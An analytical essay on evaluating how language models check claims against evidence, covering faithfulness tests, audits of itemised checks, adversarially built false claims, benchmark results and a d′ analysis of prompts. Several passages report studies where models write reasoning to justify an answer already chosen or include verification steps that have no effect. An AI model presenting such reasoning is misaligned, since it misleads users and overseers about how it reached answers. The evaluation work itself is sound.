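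The truncation test cuts the reasoning short at each step and has the model answer from what remains. If the model gives its final answer after only a few steps, that answer may not depend on the later ones. The corruption test inserts a mistake into one step, has the model write the remaining steps, and checks whether the final answer changes. In the biased-context tests, either the user suggests a wrong answer or the correct option in every worked example is "A". The written reasoning never mentioned these influences, so a drop in accuracy means something other than the stated reasons affected the answer.

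| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Decomposition in one pass | Separate checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example has answer "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

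Liu and colleagues' decomposition prompt is most like decomposition in one pass, and the results for that method are mixed. An inserted mistake changed the answer three times as often as with chain-of-thought, which suggests that the model was using its subanswers. But the answer was only slightly more sensitive to truncation, and a user's suggestion misled the model more. A model can rely on its list and still write the list to suit a particular answer. The claim under review could also act as a suggestion.

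Separate checking did best on all these tests, probably because the calls that answered the subquestions didn't include the user's suggestion. But it was 4.2 points less accurate than chain-of-thought. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, so separate checking kept only about a third of the benefit of reasoning. Because the final answer relies more on the subanswers, a mistake in one of them is also more likely to affect it.

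The experiment used only one model, which is now several generations old. The model was also given no documents with the questions, so it had to answer from memory. A model given a trial record might rely on its list more or less than this one did.

### What has changed with newer models

Later studies suggest that how much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on how hard the task is for it. Jia and Mu (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026) inserted a mistake into correct reasoning and made the model continue from there. Google's Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of mistake differed between the tasks, but the pattern held when Jia and Mu used the same kind of mistake on easy and hard problems.

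DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason, followed the inserted mistakes less often. This makes the corruption test harder to interpret, because an unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored the step or that it corrected the mistake. These two cases are difficult to tell apart. When Gemma recovered from a mistake, a judge model classified the step as ignored in 4.0% to 89.2% of cases, depending on the judge's instructions.

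Large reasoning models often settle on an answer early in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their internal activations. On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions of both the classifiers and the other model started near chance and improved gradually, which suggests that the reasoning models were still working out the answer.

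*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The models often settled on an answer in a single step, well before their reasoning ended. Stopping them at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

The most direct evidence that a model can write reasoning to fit a decision comes from experiments on whether models call an outside tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict this choice before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's activations to reverse the choice, the reasoning often justified the new one.

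Some steps that look like checks may have no effect on the model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in individual steps and measured how this affected the model's confidence in its final answer. About 35% of the steps that Kimi K2.6, a recent open-weight model, wrote for a set of mathematics problems had almost no effect. Across the models they tested, such steps included some in which a model appeared to verify its own work.

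There is also some evidence of improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning, meaning that their writing better reflected what influenced their answers, but the comparison used only one kind of misleading hint and one set of questions.

None of these newer experiments tested lists of subclaims. An early decision may still be careful, because the model processes the evidence in its prompt before it starts to write. But with current models, it is even less safe to assume that the model did its checking while writing the visible list.

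### An audit of the trial claim

It is more reliable to test whether each item's result depends on the evidence. An auditor can do this by requiring quotations, computing the verdict from the item results, and altering a true claim so that it breaks one constraint at a time.

The auditor first asks the model to give a result for each item and quote the words in the record that justify it. A program searches the record for those words, so an invented quotation fails. A person or a separate model call then reads the item and the quotation and decides whether the quotation supports the item. No line in the record would pass for the false item about women's backgrounds. The model might quote the tumour criteria, which are irrelevant, or "only Japanese women are eligible", which contradicts the item.

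Telling the model to check quotations is less effective than checking them with a program. Verma tried a prompt that told models to look for quoted words on the page and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something it doesn't. On the court opinions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong page numbers, up from 55.5%, but also flagged 16.9% of the valid citations, up from 11.6%. Some of the gain came from the model flagging citations more readily, whether or not they were valid.

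A model may quote a source accurately without having relied on the quotation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws this distinction for citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. On two sets of Wikipedia questions, a 7-billion-parameter model switched its citation to that passage about 14% of the time, even though the original source was still available. For an audit, whether the quotation supports the item matters more, because a supported item is sound however the model arrived at it.

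A program then applies the closed-world rule to the item results and compares the outcome with the model's verdict. If an item failed but the model accepted the claim, the verdict does not reflect the failure.

For the last part of the audit, the auditor needs a claim that the record supports, such as one that states all five entry requirements correctly. The auditor then makes five false versions, each with one change:

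| Item | What the record requires | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Type of cancer | Confirmed invasive breast cancer | Non-invasive breast cancer |
| HER2 status | HER2-positive | HER2-negative |
| Tumour size | Larger than 2 cm | Larger than 5 cm |
| Earlier treatment | None for breast cancer | Earlier treatment allowed |
| Who may enrol | Only Japanese women | Women of any background |

The model judges the original claim first, and every item should pass. Without this control, the auditor can't tell whether a later failure comes from the change. In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, the model cited a passage every time before it was altered and 79–90% of the time afterward. The second figure looked misleadingly alarming until they had the first for comparison.

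The model then writes a new list for each false version. Only the item that matches the change should fail.

| Result for a false version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The matching item fails and the model rejects the claim | The check works for this change |
| The list has no matching item | The model left out the constraint |
| The matching item passes | The model skipped or misjudged the check |
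| The matching item fails but the model accepts the claim | The model ignored the failure |
| Only a different item fails | The model rejected the claim for the wrong reason |
| Several unrelated items fail | The model may have chosen the verdict first |

If the matching item passes, its quotation can help explain why. An invented or irrelevant quotation suggests that the model made no real comparison, while a quotation of the correct line suggests that it misread the evidence. A judge's result for a single item can change between runs, so the auditor should run each version more than once. Running the original and the five false versions five times each would take 30 calls.

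The auditor can also leave the claim unchanged and delete the line about Japanese women from the record. Under the closed-world rule, the item about who may enrol should then fail for lack of support. If it still passes, the model may be treating the claim itself as evidence.

### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit covers only a sample, even if every false version fails as expected. If a model caught all 100 of 100 independent changes, its true miss rate for changes of that kind could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, and five changes to one claim would give much weaker evidence.

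The auditor can also break only the constraints they have noticed. If both the auditor and the model overlook a phrase, no false version will test it, and the audit will not reveal the omission.

A clean audit shows that the item results respond to changes in the claim or the record, but not how the model reached its verdict. The model could form an overall impression first and produce the item results afterward. Checking each item separately makes this less likely.

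The false versions are also easy to judge. A standard negative, for example, changes 2 cm to 5 cm. A model could catch every such change and still accept the claim that one image-recognition model is well ahead of another at most noise levels. To check that claim, the auditor would need to ask for the scores at every noise level instead of a single quotation.

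## Building false claims that test for skipped checks

Liu and colleagues needed many adversarial negatives to measure how often models miss errors less obvious than those in the trial audit. They had a language model write the negatives by corrupting the reasoning behind true claims, and one of the researchers then removed the unsuitable ones.

### From a true claim to a false one

The procedure starts with a true claim from an existing benchmark and its evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini builds a *reasoning graph* with three layers. The bottom layer has five observations, which are facts read directly from the evidence. The middle layer has three context statements, each combining at least two observations. The top layer has three interpretations, each a conclusion drawn from at least two context statements.

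GPT-5-mini then picks one statement from the upper two layers and makes it false with a small change. It leaves the observations unchanged and writes a new claim based on the false statement. Because the observations are still true, the most noticeable part of the new claim should match the evidence.

The false claim about image recognition was made with this procedure. The original, true claim was that one model scores about 0.37 at noise level 3, roughly 0.15 more than the baseline.

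| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Observations | The legend identifies both models; the axes show nine noise levels and the score; at level 3 the model scores 0.36–0.37; the baseline scores 0.21–0.22; the gap is large |
| Context | The chart allows a direct comparison at level 3; the model is ahead there by about 0.15; this supports a statement about level 3 but not about the whole range |
| Interpretation, original | The model clearly outperforms the baseline at level 3 |
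| Interpretation, corrupted | The large advantage at level 3 is representative of most noise levels |

The resulting claim is that the model keeps a substantial and consistent advantage, similar to the gap at level 3, and so outperforms the baseline at most noise levels. The claim is correct about level 3, so a reader can find the error only by checking the rest of the chart.

The instructions require GPT-5-mini to write a false claim that a reader can refute only by combining several pieces of evidence, not from a single value, table cell or sentence. The model may not invent facts, flip a number, swap a label or rely on outside knowledge. The claim should be neither ambiguous nor obviously false to a careful reader. GPT-5-mini checks the claim against these conditions and revises it if it fails any of them.

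Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to three benchmarks:

| Source | Typical errors | Claims written | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT: breast cancer trial records | Dropping a qualifier, widening the population, crediting a result to the wrong group of patients | 242 | 203 |
| SCITAB: tables from computer science papers | Comparing against inconsistent baselines, averaging wrongly, treating empty cells as zero | 230 | 200 |
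| SciVer: charts from computer science papers | Extending a local pattern to the whole chart, ignoring the boundaries between panels | 213 | 180 |

They used only trial claims about a single trial and chart claims that need a single chart. One author read every generated claim and discarded 13% to 16% of those from each source. Most of these were ambiguous because they drew a broad conclusion that the source neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted. A smaller number were accidentally true.

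### How the models did

Eight commercial models used a plain prompt to judge whether the evidence supported these claims. They also judged about 200 supported claims and 200 standard negatives from each benchmark. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model and evidence | Supported claims accepted | Standard negatives rejected | Adversarial negatives rejected | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
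| GPT-5.4, trials | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, tables | 75.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4, charts | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trials | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tables | 75.0% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, charts | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, trials | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, tables | 87.0% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 15.0 |
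| Gemini 3.0 Flash, charts | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% | 26.7 |

Gemini had the largest drop of any model, 26.7 points on charts. It wrongly accepted about 13% of the standard negatives there and 39% of the adversarial ones. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped 24.4 points on the same charts.

All eight models did worse on adversarial negatives for all three sources. Liu and colleagues say that the drops exceed the sampling error, which they put at about 3 points, but the smallest ones don't. With 200 claims of each kind, chance alone can move the difference between two such percentages by five or six points, and all of GPT-5.4's drops are within that range. The pattern across all 24 comparisons is much harder to attribute to chance, although the comparisons aren't independent because the models all judged the same claims.

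Models that accepted more of the supported claims also tended to have larger drops. Liu and colleagues think the Claude models did well on adversarial negatives mainly because they reject many claims of every kind. This is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-5.4 accepted slightly more supported claims than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly fewer adversarial negatives on all three sources, and a higher threshold can't produce both differences.

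Liu and colleagues also report that models on average accepted compositional true claims more often than the benchmarks' ordinary true claims. Compositional claims may therefore make models more willing to accept, whether or not the claims are true. If so, part of the drop on adversarial negatives comes from this general shift and would occur even if a model skipped no checks.

Larger models did better. In the open-weight Qwen3 family, small models learned to reject standard negatives well before adversarial ones. The 32-billion-parameter version rejected 93.6% of the standard negatives about trials and 73.4% of the adversarial ones. The gap was narrower on tables, and performance on charts improved little with size. Liu and colleagues call the remaining gap a structural feature of how current models verify claims. GPT-5.4's small drops make that conclusion look too strong, at least for trials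 and tables. On charts, GPT-5.4 rejected most false claims partly because it rejected claims too readily, including 44% of the true ones.

### Length, style and temperature

Adversarial negatives tend to be longer than standard ones, so models might accept them because they sound more careful. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 50 standard negatives from each source and rewrote them in a longer, more formal style, keeping the same error. Models rejected the rewritten claims about as often as the originals, so length and formality don't seem to explain the drop.

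Another possibility is that GPT-5-mini, which wrote the claims and was also one of the models tested, treats its own writing differently. To test this, Gemini 3.0 Flash rephrased 50 adversarial negatives from each source, and both models judged the original and rephrased versions.

| Evidence | GPT-5-mini: original → rephrased | Gemini 3.0 Flash: original → rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 86% → 86% | 76% → 76% |
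| Tables | 82% → 74% | 70% → 72% |
| Charts | 66% → 78% | 70% → 66% |

The figures are the share of false claims rejected. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a biased GPT-5-mini would score higher on its own wording, and they found no consistent sign of this. But a model that favours its own style might accept its own false claims more readily, which would lower its score. The result for charts fits this bias, while the result for tables is the opposite of what it would produce. With 50 claims per source, each claim changes the score by two percentage points, so the experiment could rule out only a large effect.

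The *temperature* setting, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made a big difference for small models. At temperature 0, the smallest Qwen3 model rejected 86.5% of the standard negatives about tables but only 27% of the adversarial ones. At temperature 1, it did equally well on both. The gap at temperature 0 shrank steadily as the models got larger, to 8 points at 32 billion parameters.

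Liu and colleagues say that the small model follows its strong tendency to accept at temperature 0, while at higher temperatures it sometimes correctly rejects a claim by chance. But a general tendency to accept doesn't explain why it rejected most of the standard negatives. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is unlikely to be checking tables carefully, so it may have responded to a difference in wording between the two sets. The researchers used temperature 0.6 for their main Qwen3 results but temperature 1 for the commercial models. If randomness also shrinks the measured gap in those models, the main table understates the drops.

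### What later models suggest

Liu and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.4. The closest results for later models come from a competition based on SciClaimEval, which keeps the claim the same and alters the table or figure. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 352 pairs, each with one original and one altered version of the evidence. A model gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the claim with the original evidence and rejects it with the altered version.

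Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 74.4% of the pairs right, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (69.9%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (67.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol, which Bao and colleagues added later, got 70.2%. A combination of three models accepted both versions in 65 pairs and rejected both in 31, so it erred more often by accepting than by rejecting.

These alterations usually change a cell, a label or a legend, so they are more like standard negatives and can't show whether newer models handle adversarial negatives better. They do show that a single verdict is still fairly unreliable. When the models could see both versions and had to choose the one that supported the claim, Claude Fable 5 was right 97.7% of the time. It was less reliable when it had to judge one version alone, as models usually must outside a test.

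This also means that the competition's top scores, around 98% of pairs, are easy to misread. Bao and colleagues matched the pairs by their identical claim text and used the rule that each pair has one supported and one refuted member. This raised the development-data score of their first combination of models from about 73% to 93.5% without improving how the models read the evidence.

The order of the claims within a pair can also distort results. The development file always lists the supported version first. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 97% of the time when the supported version came first and 82% when it came second. A test that uses paired claims should randomize the order within each pair or present each pair in both orders.

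Some of the labels were also wrong. One alteration made a result more statistically significant without changing the direction of the effect, so the claim labelled "refuted" was still true. The organisers agreed to remove the clearest cases. Bao and colleagues describe most of the remaining errors as undetectable, because a chart with two legend entries swapped still looks normal. But a model can reject the claim without noticing the tampering if it reads the altered chart correctly and the chart contradicts the claim.

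### Whether the false claims are really false

Wrong labels matter more when a drop is small. If 5% of the adversarial negatives were actually supported, a perfect judge would reject only 95% of them and seem to have missed the rest. GPT-5.4's drop on charts is about 9 claims out of 180, so a few wrong labels could account for much of it. Gemini's drop of about 48 claims is far harder to explain with wrong labels.

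In Liu and colleagues' paper, the author who validated the claims saw the evidence, the reasoning graph, the corrupted statement and the final claim. This made it easier to confirm the intended error, but also easier to agree that the claim was false. Someone who saw only the evidence and the final claim might have found a reading that made the claim true. The validator was a computer scientist and judged the trial claims only by whether the record supported them. No second person labelled the claims, so there is no measure of agreement between labellers.

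Liu and colleagues argue that this is enough to diagnose a weakness and that a public benchmark would need more annotators. That seems reasonable for the large drops, but less convincing as support for the claim that every model has the same problem.

Rewriting a false claim can also change its label. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to fool fact-checking models by rewording false claims. One false claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, but the evidence gives 2007. Mistral-7B's rewrite gave the year as 2007 and added that some insiders claimed the film was shot in 2005. The fact-checking model no longer rejected the claim, which would normally count as a successful attack, but the rewrite no longer contained the original falsehood.

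To detect such cases, AtomEval splits the original claim into small statements, including details such as dates, quantities and words like "only". A rewrite is valid only if it still implies all of them. Cen and colleagues tested this on 400 false claims, which two models rewrote using five strategies. Mistral-7B did worst with a strategy that removes or weakens details. These rewrites fooled a checker based on Gemma-7B on 294 of 375 claims (78.4%), but only one of the 294 still contained the original false statement.

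Other strategies preserved the falsehood more often. When GPT-4.1 turned the claims into more complex sentences, 57.1% fooled a different checker, and 51.7% both fooled it and kept the falsehood. Common quality filters couldn't distinguish rewrites that kept the falsehood from those that lost it. When GPT-4.1 removed details from the claims, its rewrites fooled the Gemma checker 41.1% of the time. Requiring the rewrites to closely resemble the original claims reduced this rate only to 40.3%, while AtomEval reduced it to 2.1%.

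AtomEval's decisions matched human labels for 87.5% of 400 rewrites, and people judged about 19% of the rewrites it passed to be invalid. Without the splitting step, that share rose to about 40%. Listing the parts of a claim does help with this task, probably because the claims are short and the usual problem is a missing detail.

Cen and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 repair 40 rewrites that had fooled a checker only by changing the claim. All 40 repaired versions passed AtomEval's test, but only 9 still fooled the checker, so most of the checker's apparent weakness had come from the changed meaning.

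The same check would be useful for the claims Gemini rephrased in the style experiment. If Gemini had softened "a substantial and consistent advantage" to "an advantage", the claim might have become true, and accepting it would have been correct. Newly written adversarial negatives need a different check because the original claim is true. Someone has to confirm that the evidence supports the conspicuous part of the new claim and that another part fails.

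### Overlooked details and relational errors

Liu and colleagues' examples don't all test the same thing. The false claim about the breast cancer trial breaks the rule against errors that readers can spot from one sentence, since a single line restricts the trial to Japanese women. That line is one of the five observations in the graph, so the claim contradicts an observation that was supposed to support it. The paper's formal definition allows such errors, but the instructions to GPT-5-mini forbid them.

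The TVmax example has a different problem. The statement that TVmax models are the most accurate in every attention setting is unsupported rather than false, because the table has no TVmax model for boxes alone. A judge following the open-world rule would be right to accept it.

The claim can also mean that every TVmax model beats every other model. On that reading, the table contradicts it, because one TVmax model scores 66.11 and several models without TVmax score above 69. The instructions exclude ambiguous claims, but this claim's two readings lead to different verdicts under the open-world rule.

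Only the chart example clearly requires the reader to combine evidence. The adversarial set therefore seems to contain at least three kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example | What shows the error | Likely benefit of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked detail | Women of any background may enrol | One line of the record | Large, if the detail is on the list |
| Relational error | The gap at level 3 holds at most noise levels | A comparison across the chart | Small, unless the list breaks up the comparison |
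| Missing evidence | TVmax is best in every attention setting | The lack of a TVmax model for boxes alone | Moderate, if each setting has its own item |

A single score for the whole set can hide what a prompt does. Suppose a third of the claims contain overlooked details and the rest contain relational errors. If asking for a list raised the rejection rate from 60% to 90% for the first group and did nothing for the second, the overall rate would rise by only 10 points. This would look like a weak general effect, even though the model now caught most of the errors it had been missing in the first group.

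Scoring the groups separately would be better. Two people who haven't seen the reasoning graphs could mark the smallest set of passages that shows each claim to be false. One passage would indicate an overlooked detail, and several would indicate a relational error. If they found no contradiction but part of the claim had no support, the claim would belong in the missing-evidence group. If they thought the evidence supported the claim, it would need to be relabeled or removed. This would also provide the independent check that the original validation lacked.

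*SciReview*, a benchmark of scientific passages written by experts, applies a similar filter from the start. Its errors are plausible in their immediate context, and its rules exclude errors that a reader could find just by looking something up, as well as assertions that merely lack support. A reader can find the remaining errors only by working through the reasoning again. A test like this isolates relational errors, but it can't measure how often a model overlooks a plain detail, which is the mistake a list is best suited to prevent.

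Each group also needs true claims written in the same style. For the trial, one could be that Japanese women with untreated, HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a tumour over 2 cm may be eligible. For the chart, one could compare the two models correctly across several noise levels. Without such claims, a prompt that makes a model reject everything would get a perfect score. The groups need to be fairly large too, because with 60 claims in a group and a rejection rate of 75%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

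### True events in a false order

Some texts contain only relational errors. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from true statements arranged to tell false stories. Every event in a story happened, but the order is wrong.

They used *AUC* (also called AUROC) to measure how well the scores ranked true texts above false ones; guessing gives 50. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2 when it judged the whole text at once, but 50.5, no better than guessing, when it checked separate facts using FActScore.

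A political example from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, shows why. One account of the first impeachment of Donald Trump had Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman, describing Trump's call with the Ukrainian president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. In fact, the memorandum came out a day earlier. Splitting the story into separate facts could give this list:

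- Schiff gave an account of the call.
- The White House released a memorandum of the call.

Both items are true. The false part was the word "before", and it belongs to neither of them.

FActScore scores a text by the share of its facts that the evidence supports. Changing the order of the facts doesn't change which ones are supported, so a true text and a reordered version get the same score. Requiring every subclaim to pass has the same weakness, because it would accept both texts. Even a perfect checker would therefore have an AUC of 50, which is almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found.

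The decomposition prompt for claims is less restrictive than FActScore because the model sees the whole claim while it writes the list. The model could add the item "Schiff's account came before the memorandum", which would fail the check, but the prompt doesn't tell it to. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers guaranteeing that splitting a claim into small facts preserves its truth.

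Skipping the list preserves the order of events, but GPT-4o-mini's score of 64.2 on the whole text is also poor, so this doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a current one might do much better in both conditions, but only if its list includes the order of events.

A later benchmark, ChronoFake, includes true articles with flashbacks so that a model can't identify false articles just by looking for jumps in time. The flashback articles start with a later event and make clear that the others came first. The benchmark has 9,925 false articles, 10,390 true ones in normal order and 10,391 true ones with flashbacks, all based on dated events from Wikipedia. Articles in the training and test sets draw on different source documents.

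Calling every ChronoFake article true would give an accuracy of about 68%. Two systems that look up evidence scored 74.6% and 76.5%. DRES, which reads only the article's text, scored 81.9%. The researchers' own system, which compares the order of events in the article with the order in the evidence, scored highest, at 89.2%.

Surprisingly, a system with no evidence did better than two that had some. In some cases, the text alone may be enough. One false article places the opening of a post office in 1868 after its closure in 1869 and its reopening in 1910, which makes no sense regardless of the evidence. But the true flashback articles also contain phrases that signal a change in time, and a trained system might learn to associate those phrases with true articles. Four systems trained only on other fake-news collections were between 55% and 70% accurate on ChronoFake, at best barely above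 the 68%. Much of the success seems to depend on having seen articles from the same benchmark.

A reordered article can imply a false order of events without stating one. If it describes Schiff's account and then the memorandum, without using "before" or "after", many readers will assume the events happened in that order. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) uses "misleading" for content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. ChronoFake can instead label such an article false, because it counts both text order and explicit time phrases as claims about the order of events.

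A model that applied the closed-world rule literally could accept the same article, because every statement in it has support. Marking that as a skipped check would be unfair unless the instructions said the implied order of events counts. Stating the order in the claim avoids this problem, since "Schiff gave his account before the White House released the memorandum" is false on any reading.

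## Measuring what the decomposition prompt changes

If the decomposition prompt raises the rejection rate for adversarial negatives, the model may have become better at spotting errors or only stricter. Telling these apart also requires the acceptance rate for supported claims. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human judgment, provides a way to combine the two rates.

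### The decision threshold and the ROC curve

Suppose a judge scores each claim on how well the evidence supports it, and accepts the claim if the score is above a decision threshold. Supported claims tend to score higher than unsupported ones, but the two groups overlap, so raising the threshold to accept fewer unsupported claims also means rejecting more supported ones.

An ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) shows this trade-off. It plots the share of supported claims that the judge accepts against the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, for every possible threshold. These are four points on one curve:

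| Threshold | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 95% | 47% |
| Lenient | 86% | 26% |
| Strict | 75% | 15% |
| Very strict | 60% | 7% |

A model that guessed at random would accept supported and unsupported claims equally often at every threshold. A better model accepts more of the supported claims while accepting the same share of unsupported ones, so its curve is higher. A prompt that changes only the threshold moves a model along its existing curve, while a prompt that helps the model distinguish supported from unsupported claims raises the curve.

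Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how high the curve is:

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that proportion of the curve below it. About 84% of the curve lies below 1, 50% below 0, 16% below −1 and 2.3% below −2. A judge that accepts 84% of supported claims and 16% of unsupported ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A much stricter judge that accepts 50% and 2.3% has a d′ of 0 − (−2), also 2. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0. All four points in the table have a d′ of about 1.73, so a random supported claim would score higher than a random unsupported one about 89% of the time.

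The *criterion*, or *c*, measures the threshold and is minus half the sum of the same two z values. When the "signal" is a supported claim, a positive *c* means the judge is strict. The two judges with a d′ of 2 have criteria of 0 and 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses d′ and *c* to study when language models decide to act.

These formulas assume that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If they do, d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever the judge sets the threshold.

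### Five prompts for one model

Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the five prompts for judging claims and plotted its acceptance rates on an ROC graph. From the most permissive to the strictest, the order was:

1. Decomposition with the open-world rule
2. Open-world rule
3. Baseline
4. Closed-world rule
5. Decomposition with the closed-world rule

The points form a smooth curve. At the strict end, Gemini accepted fewer adversarial negatives but also fewer supported claims. Even with the strictest prompt, it rejected adversarial negatives less reliably than standard ones.

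Asking for a list strengthened the effect of whichever rule came with it. Gemini became more permissive when decomposition was added to the open-world rule. If the list's main effect were a more thorough check, Gemini should have found more contradictions and accepted fewer adversarial negatives than with the rule alone.

Requiring every subclaim to pass can explain the change at the strict end, where each extra subclaim is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, but not the change at the permissive end, where each one is another chance to find a contradiction. Splitting a claim may hide some contradictions, because a chart can contradict a statement about most noise levels without contradicting any of its simpler parts. Repetition may also matter, because the decomposition prompts apply the rule to each subclaim and again to the verdict, and so state it more often than the plain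 prompts do. A prompt that repeated the rule without asking for a list would help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

They also point out that the baseline falls between the open-world and closed-world prompts, as they would expect if salient-constraint checking is a hybrid of the two rules. This is weak evidence, because a model with no particular instruction would probably fall between one told to be lenient and one told to be strict, however it checked the claims.

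Liu and colleagues conclude that prompting changes the threshold but can't overcome an underlying weakness in reasoning. They base this on the shape of the graph and don't report d′ for the five prompts. However, their separate experiment in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own answers has counts from which d′ can be calculated for three of the rules:

| Rule | Mathematics: correct / wrong answers accepted | d′ | Science: correct / wrong answers accepted | d′ |
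|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world | 81% / 39% | 1.18 | 61% / 47% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 78% / 32% | 1.22 | 62% / 42% | 0.52 |
| Closed-world | 70% / 24% | 1.23 | 57% / 32% | 0.64 |

On the mathematics problems, the stricter rules reduced both acceptance rates and left d′ almost unchanged. On the science questions, d′ rose with strictness, but each value has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the rise could be due to chance. The margin for mathematics is wider, about 0.6, because GPT-4o-mini had answered only 27 of the problems correctly. These prompts didn't ask for a list, so the results show the effect of the rules alone.

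### Calculating d′ for the clinical trial claims

The published acceptance rates for clinical trial claims also allow a comparison between models. All of these results come from the baseline prompt.

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Adversarial negatives accepted | d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 11.3% | 2.06 | 1.76–2.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 13.8% | 1.79 | 1.50–2.07 |
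| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 26.1% | 1.73 | 1.44–2.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.6% | 1.19 | 0.93–1.45 |

For Gemini, z(86.1%) is 1.085 and z(26.1%) is −0.640, so the difference, d′, is 1.73. The intervals use a standard approximation in which the variance of z for a rate *p* measured on *n* claims is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nh*²), where *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at z(*p*). The variance of d′ is the sum of the variances for the two rates. With about 200 claims of each kind, the margin is roughly ±0.3.

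Gemini accepted almost twice as many adversarial negatives as Sonnet, although the two have nearly the same d′. Gemini's threshold is lower, with *c* at −0.22 compared with 0.20 for Sonnet, a gap about four times its standard error. If Gemini kept its d′ but used Sonnet's threshold, it would accept about 75% of supported claims and 15% of adversarial negatives, close to Sonnet's actual rates.

A different threshold can't explain why Gemini does worse on adversarial negatives than on standard ones. It accepted 13.4% of the standard negatives, which gives a d′ of 2.19. Both calculations use the same supported claims, so the 0.47 difference in d′ (interval 0.18 to 0.75) comes only from the false claims. Adversarial negatives are therefore harder for Gemini to tell from ordinary supported claims. The gap would probably be smaller with compositional true claims, which models accept more readily.

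The margins also mean that the smooth curve from the experiment with five prompts rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. Suppose that listing subclaims raised Gemini's d′ by 0.2. If it still accepted 75% of supported claims, its false acceptances would fall from about 15% to 10%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but a test with 200 claims of each kind would usually miss it. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,700 claims of each kind, or fewer if the analysis compared the two prompts claim by claim.

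### Whether the models share one curve

Liu and colleagues argue that model families differ in their thresholds for accepting claims rather than in their ability to reason, because Sonnet's result lies on the curve formed by Gemini's results under five prompts. The d′ values are consistent with this, but also with a real difference of about 0.4 in either direction. If a judge's d′ were 0.4 higher than Gemini's, it would falsely accept half as many claims as Gemini when both accepted 75% of supported claims.

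The other models fit the argument less well. GPT-5.4 made fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet, but the difference on any one source could be chance. Averaged over trials, tables and charts, its d′ is 0.22 higher than Sonnet's (interval −0.02 to 0.46) and 0.31 higher than Gemini's (interval 0.08 to 0.55). GPT-4o-mini is clearly on a lower curve, since on the trials it accepted far fewer supported claims than Gemini and about as many adversarial negatives.

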